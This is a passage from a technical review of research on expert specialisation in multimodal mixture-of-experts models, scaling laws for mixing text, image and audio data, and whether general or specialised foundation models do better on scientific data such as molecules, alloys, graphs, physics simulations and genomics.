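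Marsili and colleagues point out that Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL have 128 experts per layer and Kimi-VL has only 64, which might explain the difference. Each expert can specialise more narrowly when there are more of them. But Shukor and colleagues found clear specialisation with only eight experts, so a small number doesn't prevent it.

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, found the opposite in models with 16 experts. They trained the models on text, images and audio and compared how often each modality used each expert. On a scale from 0 for identical use to 1 for no overlap, the difference between text and images was 0.003 to 0.004 in their largest model and at most 0.026 in their smallest. The router chose two of the 16 experts for each token, the same proportion as Shukor and colleagues' one in eight, so that proportion can't explain the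 disagreement either.

Khandelwal and colleagues suspect that their load-balancing loss spread each modality across all the experts. The effect of such a loss depends on which tokens it covers. Balancing the load over a large mixed batch allows text and images to use different experts, but balancing it within a small batch that happens to contain only text pushes text towards every expert. Their image format could also matter, because they converted images into discrete tokens from a fixed vocabulary, much like words.

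Kimi-VL differs from the other two released models in training as well as size. To test the effect of the number of experts directly, researchers could train one design with 64 and with 128 experts, using the same data and load-balancing loss.

### Different inputs or different computations

The router sends tokens to different experts when the tokens' activations differ, whether or not they need different processing. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing reflects the geometry of the activations, which may not match human categories. Two experts could perform the same computation on differently oriented inputs, as might happen with the two rotated boards in Chawla and colleagues' Othello model. Counting which tokens go to each expert would then show complete separation, even though both experts had learned the same computation.

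The label "text expert" may also be too simple. *RouterInterp* (2026) proposes that each expert handles many scattered, very narrow topics instead of one coherent domain. This is similar to superposition, in which one set of neurons represents many unrelated features.

Some evidence suggests that routing follows meaning, not only superficial differences. In Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, Marsili and colleagues found that the activations for image patches clustered more by dataset, such as medical scans or mathematical diagrams, than by colour or position. Text tokens clustered more by part of speech than by dataset. Related kinds of object also tended to share experts, including pairs that look different, such as jellyfish and sea slugs. Across 19,900 pairs, the correlation between distance in meaning and overlap in experts was −0.38, so meaning accounts for only part of the pattern.

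Removing experts is a better test of whether the model needs them. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) found that removing all of Qwen3-VL's vision-exclusive experts didn't change its performance. Removing random sets of the same size lowered its score by 2.4 points on average across five main tests, so the vision-exclusive experts mattered less than randomly chosen ones.

The researchers also removed 424 "dual-use" experts, which process both modalities, and measured the effect on eight tests with images:

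| Experts removed | Positions affected | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | All | 31.5 points |
| Dual-use | Image tokens only | 1.0 points |
| Dual-use | Text tokens only | 30.0 points |
| All experts | Image tokens only | 3.6 points |

So even for questions about images, the model relied on its experts mainly at the text tokens. Removing the dual-use experts also lowered the score on ARC-Easy, which has no images, by 22 points. Attention presumably carries the visual information to the text tokens, where experts that also handle ordinary text process it. This fits Nikankin and colleagues' finding that the parts of a dense model that process the question and produce the answer are interchangeable between pictures and text.

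The result may depend on the image encoder. Qwen3-VL's encoder extracts much of an image's content before the first expert processes it, whereas a model that starts from raw patches might rely much more on its vision experts. Even Qwen3-VL relied more on them for reading text in images. The importance of experts at image tokens also varied among the three models in the study, with average losses of 2, 3 and 26 points.

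Marsili and colleagues translated each expert's row of the router matrix into its closest words and used these to label the experts by subject. They then fine-tuned only the experts for a target subject and some shared parts of the model. Qwen3-VL reached 64.6% on mathematics, compared with 60.8% when they trained the same number of random experts, and 53.7% on medical images, compared with 52.0%. However, training random experts without the mathematics label worked as well for mathematics as training the labelled ones. The labels can therefore help to show which experts to train for a new skill, but other experts may be able to learn it too.

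An expert that processes mostly text tokens or mostly image tokens receives different inputs from other experts, but it may not compute anything different. Researchers could test this by sending image tokens to text experts and measuring how much performance drops. Nikankin and colleagues ran a similar test on parts of circuits.

### Learned, imposed and no separation

Developers can also assign parts of a model to each modality in advance. The simplest way is to share the attention heads but give text and images separate MLPs. *Mixture-of-Transformers* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also gave each modality its own attention matrices and normalisation layers, but still let tokens from all modalities attend to one another. In a 7-billion-parameter setting where the model generated both text and images, this design matched an ordinary dense model while using 55.8% as much computation.

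Other developers leave the choice to the router. Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) list both kinds of design in *Positioning the Role of Mixture-of-Expert in Multimodal Learning*. ERNIE 5.0, for example, routes text, images, video and audio without regard to modality.

Tong and colleagues compared these approaches using the same data and the same amount of computation:

| Design | Image encoder | Text perplexity | Image-generation score |
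|---|---|---|---|
| One MLP per layer for everything | SD-VAE | 15.93 | 0.45 |
| Separate MLPs for text and images | SD-VAE | 15.13 | 0.47 |
| Separate MLPs for text and images | SigLIP 2 | 15.06 | 0.57 |
| Mixture of experts | SigLIP 2 | 12.49 | 0.63 |

Lower perplexity is better, and the other score measures how well generated images match their prompts. Separate MLPs did better than shared ones, and learned routing did much better than either. Learned routing also beat Mixture-of-Transformers on both measures.

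Although the models used equal computation, they differed in size. The model with separate MLPs had 2.3 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for the fully shared model and about 13.5 billion for the usual 256-expert design. Tong and colleagues found that adding experts improved performance on both text and images while the computation per token stayed the same. Much of the mixture-of-experts model's advantage could therefore come from its extra parameters, whichever tokens they process. A version with 32 experts would have had 2.3 billion parameters and made a fairer comparison with separate MLPs.

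Shukor and colleagues found that learned routing beat fixed text and image experts on captions and on documents that mix text with images. The fixed design again seems to have had only two blocks per layer, compared with eight for learned routing. Their mixture-of-experts models also beat dense models with the same number of active parameters, but the advantage shrank as the models grew. We would expect this if separation matters most when capacity is scarce.

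Imposing a little more separation between text and images adds almost nothing once a model has learned routing. When Tong and colleagues reserved one always-active expert for text and another for images, perplexity fell from 14.802 to 14.785.

The benefit of separate MLPs may also depend on the data. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, separate MLPs slightly worsened text prediction when the data contained real photographs, while Tong and colleagues found a clear improvement with real images. The evidence that learned routing outperforms fixed separation is more consistent, but nobody has yet compared the two at equal total size and computation.

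### Scaling laws for text and images

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models and fitted the usual form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters (active ones, for mixtures of experts), D is the number of training tokens, and E is the lowest loss any model could reach. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. From such a law, developers can work out how to divide a larger budget between size and data. With ten times as much computation, a dense model should have about 3.4 times as many parameters and 3.0 times as many tokens. A mixture-of-experts model should have 2.3 times as many active parameters and 4.5 times as many tokens.

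These figures are averages over text and image data. Tong and colleagues fitted the two separately and found that, in dense models, the best number of tokens grows faster with model size for images than for text. If images and text need the same amount of data at 1 billion parameters, images need about 14 times as much as text at 100 billion. A single dense model can't be the ideal size for both. A mixture of experts halved the difference between the two growth rates, perhaps because text can use many experts without making every image token pass through them.

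Tong and colleagues found that joint training did little harm. With 10²¹ arithmetic operations, the joint mixture-of-experts model had a text perplexity of 12.3, compared with 12.0 for a text-only model, and produced slightly better images than an image-only model.

### A law for mixing data

Khandelwal and colleagues extended the scaling law to include the effects of one modality on another. They fitted it to mixture-of-experts models with between 457 million and 8.3 billion parameters, trained on up to 150 billion tokens of text, images and audio. The loss on modality m is

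L_m = E_m + A_m / [N · exp(c_m(1 − h_m))]^α_m + B_m / [U_m · φ_m(r_m) · exp(Σ_k v_km h_k)]^β_m

Here N is the total number of parameters, U_m is the number of unique tokens of modality m, and h_m is that modality's share of the training data. The sum runs over the other modalities k. The law changes the ordinary one in three ways:

- **Capacity.** If c_m is negative, data from other modalities reduces the number of parameters effectively available to m.
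- **Transfer.** If v_km is positive, data from modality k works like extra data for m. If it is negative, k interferes with m.
- **Repetition.** φ_m(r_m) is the value of going through the same data r_m times, measured in passes over fresh data.

These are the fitted values:

| Modality being learned | Effect of text (v) | Effect of images (v) | Effect of audio (v) | Capacity (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
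| Text | – | −0.558 | +0.146 | −0.46 |
| Images | −0.583 | – | +0.130 | −0.85 |
| Audio | −0.102 | −0.795 | – | −1.87 |

Text and images interfere with each other, and images interfere most with audio. For instance, adding 100 billion image tokens to 1 trillion text tokens makes images 9.1% of the total. This multiplies the effective amount of text by exp(−0.558 × 0.091), or about 0.95, which is equivalent to losing roughly 50 billion text tokens. The two small positive effects of audio are not reliably different from zero, so Khandelwal and colleagues describe audio as inert for the other modalities.

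But audio still reduces the capacity available to text under this law, because the capacity term treats all other data alike. In a mixture of 10% audio and 90% text, the reduction is about 4.5%. Khandelwal and colleagues tried a version with a separate capacity effect for each pair of modalities, but it didn't predict the losses of larger models any better.

The transfer values are also less certain than they look. Removing all six from the law did not increase its average error, although the worst error rose from 2.16% to 2.61%. Removing the capacity term increased the average error by 38%. The evidence that modalities compete is therefore stronger than the evidence about which modality harms which. Since the experts in these models showed almost no preference for a modality, the researchers suggest that the modalities compete because they share the same experts.

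Captions may be another source of interference. Tong and colleagues found that adding video without captions did not harm text prediction, but adding captioned images did. They attribute the harm to the captions, which differ from ordinary text. Khandelwal and colleagues' images were also captioned, so some of the apparent interference from images in their results could come from the captions.

The effect of text on image performance depends on the task. When Khandelwal and colleagues fitted image understanding and image generation separately, text helped with understanding (+0.400) and interfered with generation (−0.716). Tong and colleagues found that text helped with generation too. The two teams represented images differently, which might explain the disagreement.

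Repeated data loses value quickly. For images, a second pass is worth 63% of a pass over fresh data, a third 23% and a fifth only 3%. Audio data keeps its value somewhat longer, with a third pass worth 43% and a fifth 14%. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore advise against more than two passes in most cases and recommend using the computation for new data or a larger model.

They also used the law to plan the training of a 120-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. In their example, developers have 15 trillion unique tokens of text, 1 trillion of images and 500 billion of audio, and care equally about all three. The best mix predicted by the law uses only 9.7 trillion text tokens, with 2.6 passes through the images and 5.3 through the audio. Both numbers of passes exceed the two-pass guideline because there are no more unique images or audio, and because equal weighting makes even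 a small improvement in audio worth giving up some text.

On three new training runs, eight of the law's nine predictions were within 2.6% of the actual loss. The largest model in those runs had 12.6 billion parameters and was trained on 200 billion tokens, so the recommended mixture is an extrapolation of almost tenfold in model size and 75-fold in data.

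## General and specialised models for scientific data

Text and images often describe the same things, so learning how they relate can improve a model. Scientific datasets can have much less in common. A DNA sequence, a satellite photograph and a simulation of water in porous rock differ in both format and subject. Separately trained models of matter often represent it in similar ways, but joint training on scientific data can still make a model worse, and small specialised models remain hard to outperform in several fields.

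### Fifty-nine models of matter

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, many of them versions of the same design. Some take a molecule as a string of characters, such as "CCO" for ethanol. Others take the position of every atom and predict the structure's energy and the forces on its atoms. The protein models take either a sequence of amino acids or a folded shape. The comparison also included three general language models.

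The researchers passed the same structures through the models and recorded the last hidden layer's activations. They averaged the activations over the atoms, so each structure had one vector whatever its size. Their main measure was CKNNA, a version of CKA that counts only pairs of structures that are close neighbours in both models.

Models with the same type of input agreed most. String models and atom-position models agreed less with each other, but still more than any language and image models that Huh and colleagues had compared. The molecules in this test were small and close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the strings contained most of the relevant information about shape. For proteins, sequence models and structure models agreed nearly twice as strongly as the best pairs of string and atom-position models did for small molecules.

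Among models that predict the energy of materials, the more accurate ones had representations more similar to those of UMA Medium, the most accurate model. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models are converging on a common representation of physical reality.

Shared training data could explain part of this trend. UMA and many of the other models were trained on OMat24, the collection of materials used for the test. Training on OMat24 should make a model more accurate on these materials and more similar to UMA. But the trend also appears within families of models that differ only in size, and shared data can't explain that.

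Studies disagree about how closely these models align. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that Li and Walsh found almost no overlap between nearest neighbours in the Orb-v3 and MACE model families, while Edamadaka and colleagues found strong alignment between MACE and some Orb-v3 models. It recommends repeating the analysis with measures corrected for chance, because Gröger and colleagues' correction removed much of a similar trend in image and language models. For proteins, some of the agreement may come from common ancestry, since related proteins tend to have similar sequences and shapes.

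### Familiar and unfamiliar structures

Edamadaka and colleagues also asked whether models contain the same information about a structure. They used a measure called information imbalance. For each structure, find its nearest neighbour in model A, then look up that neighbour's rank in model B, where the closest structure has rank 1:

imbalance(A → B) = (2/N) × average rank in B

N is the number of structures. A value near 0 means that A's neighbours predict B's, and a value near 1 means that they predict them no better than chance. The imbalance from B to A can differ when one model has more information than the other.

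On materials like those in their training data, the weaker models had little in common, and each seemed to have learned a different partial solution. Models trained on the same data were more alike than models with the same architecture.

The researchers then tested the models on OMol25, a set of larger and more varied molecules that most of the models had not trained on. Nearly all the models did poorly, yet the imbalance between them was low, and they now grouped by architecture instead of training data. Edamadaka and colleagues describe this as a collapse onto a representation that lacks important information about the molecules.

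Low imbalance alone doesn't prove a collapse, because two models that both represented the molecules well would also score low, so the conclusion also depends on the models' large errors. The agreement was fairly coarse, since CKNNA was lower on the unfamiliar molecules than on the familiar materials. If a molecule's nearest neighbour in one model typically ranks 100th out of 50,000 in another, the imbalance is only 0.004, but the neighbour falls outside the 25 that CKNNA considers.

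Agreement between models is therefore not a reliable sign that they have learned the right structure. MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well but had little in common with the other accurate models. Orb-v3, which was more similar to the others, did much better than MACE-OFF on a broader chemistry test.

### From separate models to one model

Even strong agreement between separate models would not show that one model trained on all their data would use the same parts for each dataset. CKNNA, like CKA, does not change when a representation is rotated, so two separate subnetworks could score as highly as a shared one.

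The comparison also involves two models processing the same structure, whereas sharing within one model requires that it use the same parts to process different kinds of matter. In two-dimensional plots of several models' activations, molecules and materials occupied separate regions. Such plots can distort distances, and inputs in separate regions may still use the same neurons, so ablation or a similar test would be needed to determine whether the parts are shared.

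*UMA* (2025), from Meta, describes models trained jointly on half a billion atomic structures, including molecules, materials and catalysts. Without further training, a single model did about as well as specialised models or better. The medium version has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for any one structure, through a design called a mixture of linear experts. The user also selects a task, such as molecules or materials. The results therefore show that one model can cover these fields, but not that it does so with one set of shared weights.

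### Alloys with unequal amounts of data

In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (Kang, 2025), joint training made predictions clearly worse. The models were small feedforward networks, not transformers. They used an alloy's composition to predict its electrical resistivity, its hardness, and whether it solidifies as a glass. The data contained 52,388 measurements of resistivity but only 800 of hardness and 840 of glass formation.

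Kang scored predictions of resistivity and hardness by R², the share of the variation in the measurements that a model explains. A joint network had a lower R² than separate networks, at 0.844 versus 0.897 for resistivity and 0.694 versus 0.832 for hardness. The joint network found more of the glass-forming alloys, 72% versus 62%, but with some loss of precision.

One proposed cause is that resistivity and hardness depend on composition through different formulas. Kang calculated from these formulas that the two tasks' gradients would be 66 to 75 degrees apart, but the gradients measured in the trained network were on average almost exactly at right angles. Simple polynomial terms for each element also predicted both properties better than the formula that hardness was supposed to follow.

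The unequal amounts of data are a better explanation. Kang repeated the joint training with fewer resistivity measurements:

| Resistivity measurements | R² for hardness |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.830 |
| 5,000 | 0.866 |
| 10,000 | 0.845 |
| 25,000 | 0.756 |
| 52,388 | 0.668 |

With up to 10,000 resistivity measurements, the joint network did about as well on hardness as the separate one. The two properties can therefore share layers without harm, although sharing may not improve predictions. Training on resistivity first and then on hardness gave an R² of 0.860, not significantly different from the 0.868 for hardness alone.

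The training settings also matter. Kang had multiplied the hardness loss by 65 to compensate for the small number of hardness measurements. With a factor of 10, R² for hardness was 0.761, and gradient surgery (removing the conflicting parts of gradients) raised it to 0.855. In another experiment, a joint network trained on the same three properties reached 0.897 for resistivity, matching the separate network. The harm in the main experiment therefore seems to come mostly from how the network was trained on very uneven data.

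### Graphs that gain little from more domains

Graph data consists of nodes and links, such as scientific papers and the citations between them. *More Domains, No Gains?* (Tong, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studies graph neural networks, which update each node by combining it with its neighbours. The models learn from several graphs without labels and then have to represent a new one. The study used six graphs: three of citations, one of researchers who write papers together, and two of products that people buy together.

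Increasing the number of training graphs from one to five changed the accuracy of four existing methods on the new graph by at most 0.63 percentage points. This is closer to no transfer than to harmful transfer. Total training stayed fixed, so each graph received less of it as the number of graphs grew.

Tong and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that repeatedly combining neighbouring nodes makes them look alike, which hides information in their own attributes. The second is that the parts that translate between graphs start from random values, so the graphs disrupt one another early in training. In two existing methods, the training loss sometimes rose by 249% or 371% from one pass through the graphs to the next.

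Their own method, FLO, trains a second network that sees only the nodes' attributes, not their links. Each network learns from a slowly changing average of the other's weights, which smooths out the effect of switching between graphs. Training FLO on five graphs instead of one raised accuracy on all six targets, by 1.37 to 6.31 points. The graphs therefore contained transferable information that the earlier methods had failed to learn.

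The final advantage was modest for classifying nodes, with an average accuracy of 87.1% against 86.7% for the best existing method. It was larger for predicting missing links, at 71.1% against 62.1%. The researchers fixed the random seed, so the results don't show how much the gains vary between training runs.

### Physics models with routed experts

Simulations of different physical systems follow different equations, and training one network on a mixture of them can greatly increase its error. Wang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Operator Transformer for Large-Scale PDE Pre-Training*, trained a dense network on several simulation datasets. The average error was 80% higher than with separate training when the datasets followed the same equations with different settings. Mixing three different types of equation raised the error by up to 5,000%.

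One remedy is to send each type of physics to its own experts. *Eradicating Negative Transfer in Multi-Physics Foundation Models via Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) trained a transformer with one shared expert and two routed experts on equal amounts of data about flow in open channels and flow through porous material. On new data, the router sent every open-channel token to one routed expert and every porous-material token to the other. The squared errors were small, at 2.5 millionths for open channels and 1.8 millionths for porous material.

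But Sharma and Sharma report no dense model of matching size and no model trained on only one of the two systems. Without these comparisons, we can't tell whether there was any negative transfer to remove, or whether the routing removed it. The clean split is also weaker evidence than it looks, because with two experts and equal amounts of two kinds of data, it perfectly satisfies the load-balancing loss. They themselves say that their evidence establishes the split and the low errors, and that readers should interpret it carefully.

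Wang and colleagues did make the missing comparison, with a model that replaces attention with another way of combining positions. It has two shared experts and 16 routed ones, of which it uses four at a time. The table gives the relative errors of jointly trained models before any fine-tuning, along with the best result from six smaller designs trained on each dataset alone:

| Dataset | Best small model, trained on this dataset alone | Dense joint model, 122 million parameters | Routed joint model, 90 million active parameters |
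|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressible flow, low viscosity | 15.6% | 5.69% | 5.52% |
| Incompressible flow, higher viscosity | 0.32% | 0.71% | 0.58% |
| Compressible flow | 16.1% | 2.24% | 0.96% |
| Shallow water | 0.20% | 0.25% | 0.29% |
| Diffusion and reaction | 1.20% | 2.88% | 3.42% |
| Flow around and through various shapes | 0.444% | 1.13% | 0.448% |

The routed model beat the dense one on four datasets and lost on two, so routing seems to reduce interference without removing it. The comparison isn't fully matched, because the routed model also stores experts it doesn't use for a given input. After fine-tuning on each dataset, the dense model kept its lead only on diffusion and reaction.

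On four of the six datasets, the best small model did at least as well as the routed joint model, with fewer than 3 million parameters. Choosing the best of six designs for each dataset favours the small models, but a developer who needs a model for only one dataset could choose the same way.

Training on more kinds of physics does not reliably improve a model. *HotPOT* (2026) reports that expanding a dense model's training data from six datasets to twelve raised its error on some of the original six. *HotPOT* also argues that experts with identical designs may struggle to learn very different equations. Its model has a shared encoder, but each expert combines learned predictions with numerical operations suited to its own equation.

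### Foundation models and supervised baselines

Developers train a foundation model once on a large, broad collection of data, then adapt it to many tasks. In language, this approach quickly replaced training a new model for each task. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024, presented at ICLR 2025) tested whether the same had happened in genomics, satellite imaging and time-series forecasting.

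Their rivals to the foundation models used only the labelled data for each task. For genomics and satellite images, they took standard convolutional networks, which combine nearby positions with fixed patterns of weights. An automatic search then chose how wide and how spread out those patterns should be. For time series, they used linear autoregression, a method that is about a century old:

prediction = c + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₅₁₂x₅₁₂

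Here x₁ is the latest value, x₂ the one before it, and so on. The model has at most 512 weights and one constant. Earlier comparisons had usually limited such models to about the last five values.

| Field | Number of tasks | Measure | Best foundation model | Tuned supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics | 18 | Average score (higher is better) | 0.725 | 0.761 |
| Satellite images | 9 | Average score (higher is better) | 78.8 | 77.9 |
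| Time series | 28 | Average error (lower is better) | 0.538 | 0.551 |

The supervised models outperformed the foundation models in genomics and came close to them in the other two fields. In genomics, the supervised models had at most 10.5 million parameters, while some of the foundation models had 2.5 billion. Much of the supervised models' advantage there came from one group of tasks, which involve chemical changes to the proteins that DNA wraps around.

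Foundation models should help most when labels are scarce. When Xu and colleagues gave every model only 20% of the labelled data, two foundation models beat the supervised approach in genomics, and one did in each of the other fields. The supervised models were therefore still competitive, though broad training might give a larger advantage with even fewer labels.

Each foundation model in this study covers mainly one field, so the study compares broad training within a field with training on a single task. It doesn't directly compare a general model with specialised ones across fields. Its results show that a large and varied dataset doesn't guarantee a useful representation for the tasks people care about.

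### Evidence since that study

*Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) supports this result, noting that small task-specific models still often do better than foundation models, and suggests a reason for it. Foundation models for DNA usually learn by predicting hidden pieces of a sequence from the rest. The surrounding DNA gives little information about a hidden piece, so the models' predictions are uncertain. Predictions also differ between models, and the models make little use of the relationships between positions. If this is right, the problem lies in the training task, and training on more DNA may not be enough to solve it.

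Specialised pretraining seems to add little for satellite images. *Do Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?* (2025) trained one image model on ImageNet, which contains almost no satellite images, and another of the same type on a satellite collection of similar size. The satellite-trained model had no consistent advantage, though the paper tested only models with fewer than 100 million parameters.

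The results from brain scans are more favourable to foundation models. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026) describes a competition in which models had to learn from a few labelled scans and work on scans from another continent. Supervised models did poorly under these conditions. The best foundation models beat even supervised models trained on scans from the same source as the test scans. When many labels were available, as in predicting a person's age from a scan, supervised models remained highly competitive.

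The choice therefore depends a good deal on how many labels a developer has and how much the new data differs from the old. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reviews whether foundation models can replace specialised ones and describes the evidence as uneven. It draws on 21 studies of graphs but only three of chemistry and two of protein structure, and most benchmarks were not designed to test replacement directly.

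### Retinal images

Specialised training may also transfer to related kinds of data, depending on how the model learns. In *When Specialization Helps (and Hurts)*, Pulvirenti, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models, including foundation models trained on colour photographs of the retina and models trained on ordinary images. They used three tasks based on retinal angiograms, which show a dye moving through the blood vessels. Angiograms show the same anatomy as the photographs but look very different.

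The pretraining objective made a large difference. Retinal models trained with DINOv2, which teaches a model to represent different views of one image similarly, consistently did better on angiograms. So did models trained to reconstruct an image from compact codes called tokens. Models trained as masked autoencoders, which fill in the missing pixels of partly hidden images, transferred less well. Their attention patterns had become more uniform, and the researchers describe them as overspecialised.

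Training on the same retinal photographs could therefore produce either a broadly useful representation or a narrow one. But the evidence comes from only six models, and the link between uniform attention and poor transfer is a correlation. A stronger test would train one architecture on one set of photographs and vary only the training objective.

Specialised retinal training may not be worth its cost for most tasks. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) compares a 303-million-parameter retinal foundation model with compact models of 27 to 29 million parameters. It finds the specialised model worthwhile only for fine-grained grading of disease severity when some grades are very rare.

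### One architecture for different tasks

Different kinds of data might need different architectures as well as different weights. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, tested this by adapting the transformer to one dataset at a time. The main change was to the activation function φ, the simple nonlinear function in each MLP neuron:

MLP output = W′ φ(Wx + b) + b′

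A standard transformer uses a fixed, smooth curve for φ. The researchers replaced it with a line made of many short straight segments, whose shape could be adjusted during training. They trained several models at once with different weights but the same φ. The weights learned from one part of the data and φ from another, so that φ would not suit only one set of weights. They then froze φ and trained new models from scratch, on the same dataset or a different one.

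The eight test tasks were small algorithmic ones, such as adding numbers, matching parentheses and copying a sequence. The tuned architectures learned much faster than the standard transformer, and on addition they needed only a half to a third as many steps. On nested arithmetic, they also solved new problems that the standard transformer got wrong, even though it had fit its training data perfectly.

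These benefits rarely carried over to other tasks. An architecture tuned for addition also worked well for addition with the digits reversed, but most others helped only on the task they were tuned for, and many did worse than a standard transformer on the rest. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in genomics. When they repeated their automatic search 15 times on each of three tasks, it produced similar convolutional networks for the same task and different ones for different tasks.

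On seven language and code datasets, by contrast, including children's stories, Shakespeare, Wikipedia, Java and Python, the tuned architectures were only slightly better than the standard one. On the stories, tuning changed accuracy by −0.1 to +2.4 percentage points across 12 model sizes. Architectures tuned on one dataset also worked almost equally well on the others. Tuning helped somewhat more on code than on ordinary text.

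We can express what this means for a general model as a cost:

cost of architecture a on task t = (best score on t) − (score of a on t)

Almost any of the tuned architectures performs well on all the language and code datasets, as does the standard transformer, but no single tested architecture performs well on all the algorithmic tasks. This may be because every large collection of text requires many different skills, so its best architecture is a compromise, while an algorithmic task requires only one or two skills and works best with an architecture that suits them exactly.

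The disadvantage of using one architecture also depends on how long the models train. Teney and colleagues compared the algorithmic models after a fixed number of steps, because on several tasks both the standard and tuned versions eventually reach perfect accuracy. For those tasks, one architecture is enough with sufficient training. For tasks where the standard transformer never generalises well, such as copying sequences longer than those in training, more steps may not help.

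Scientific data could favour either general or specialised models. For example, rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy. Some models have this symmetry built into their architecture, while some Orb-v3 models learn it through an extra training penalty. Edamadaka and colleagues found that these Orb-v3 models represented small molecules much like models with the symmetry built in, while versions without the penalty did not. A general architecture may therefore be enough when training can supply the missing structure, although Li and Walsh's results call this comparison, among others, into question.

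Tasks that suit the same architecture also don't necessarily share weights. Text and code, for example, could use separate sets of the same kind of neuron. Conversely, tasks that prefer different activation functions could coexist in one model if its experts had different designs. The experiments used tiny models, with one to four layers, and changed little besides the activation functions. Teney and colleagues propose tuning one architecture on several tasks at once, which would show whether the algorithmic tasks need different designs or a good compromise exists.
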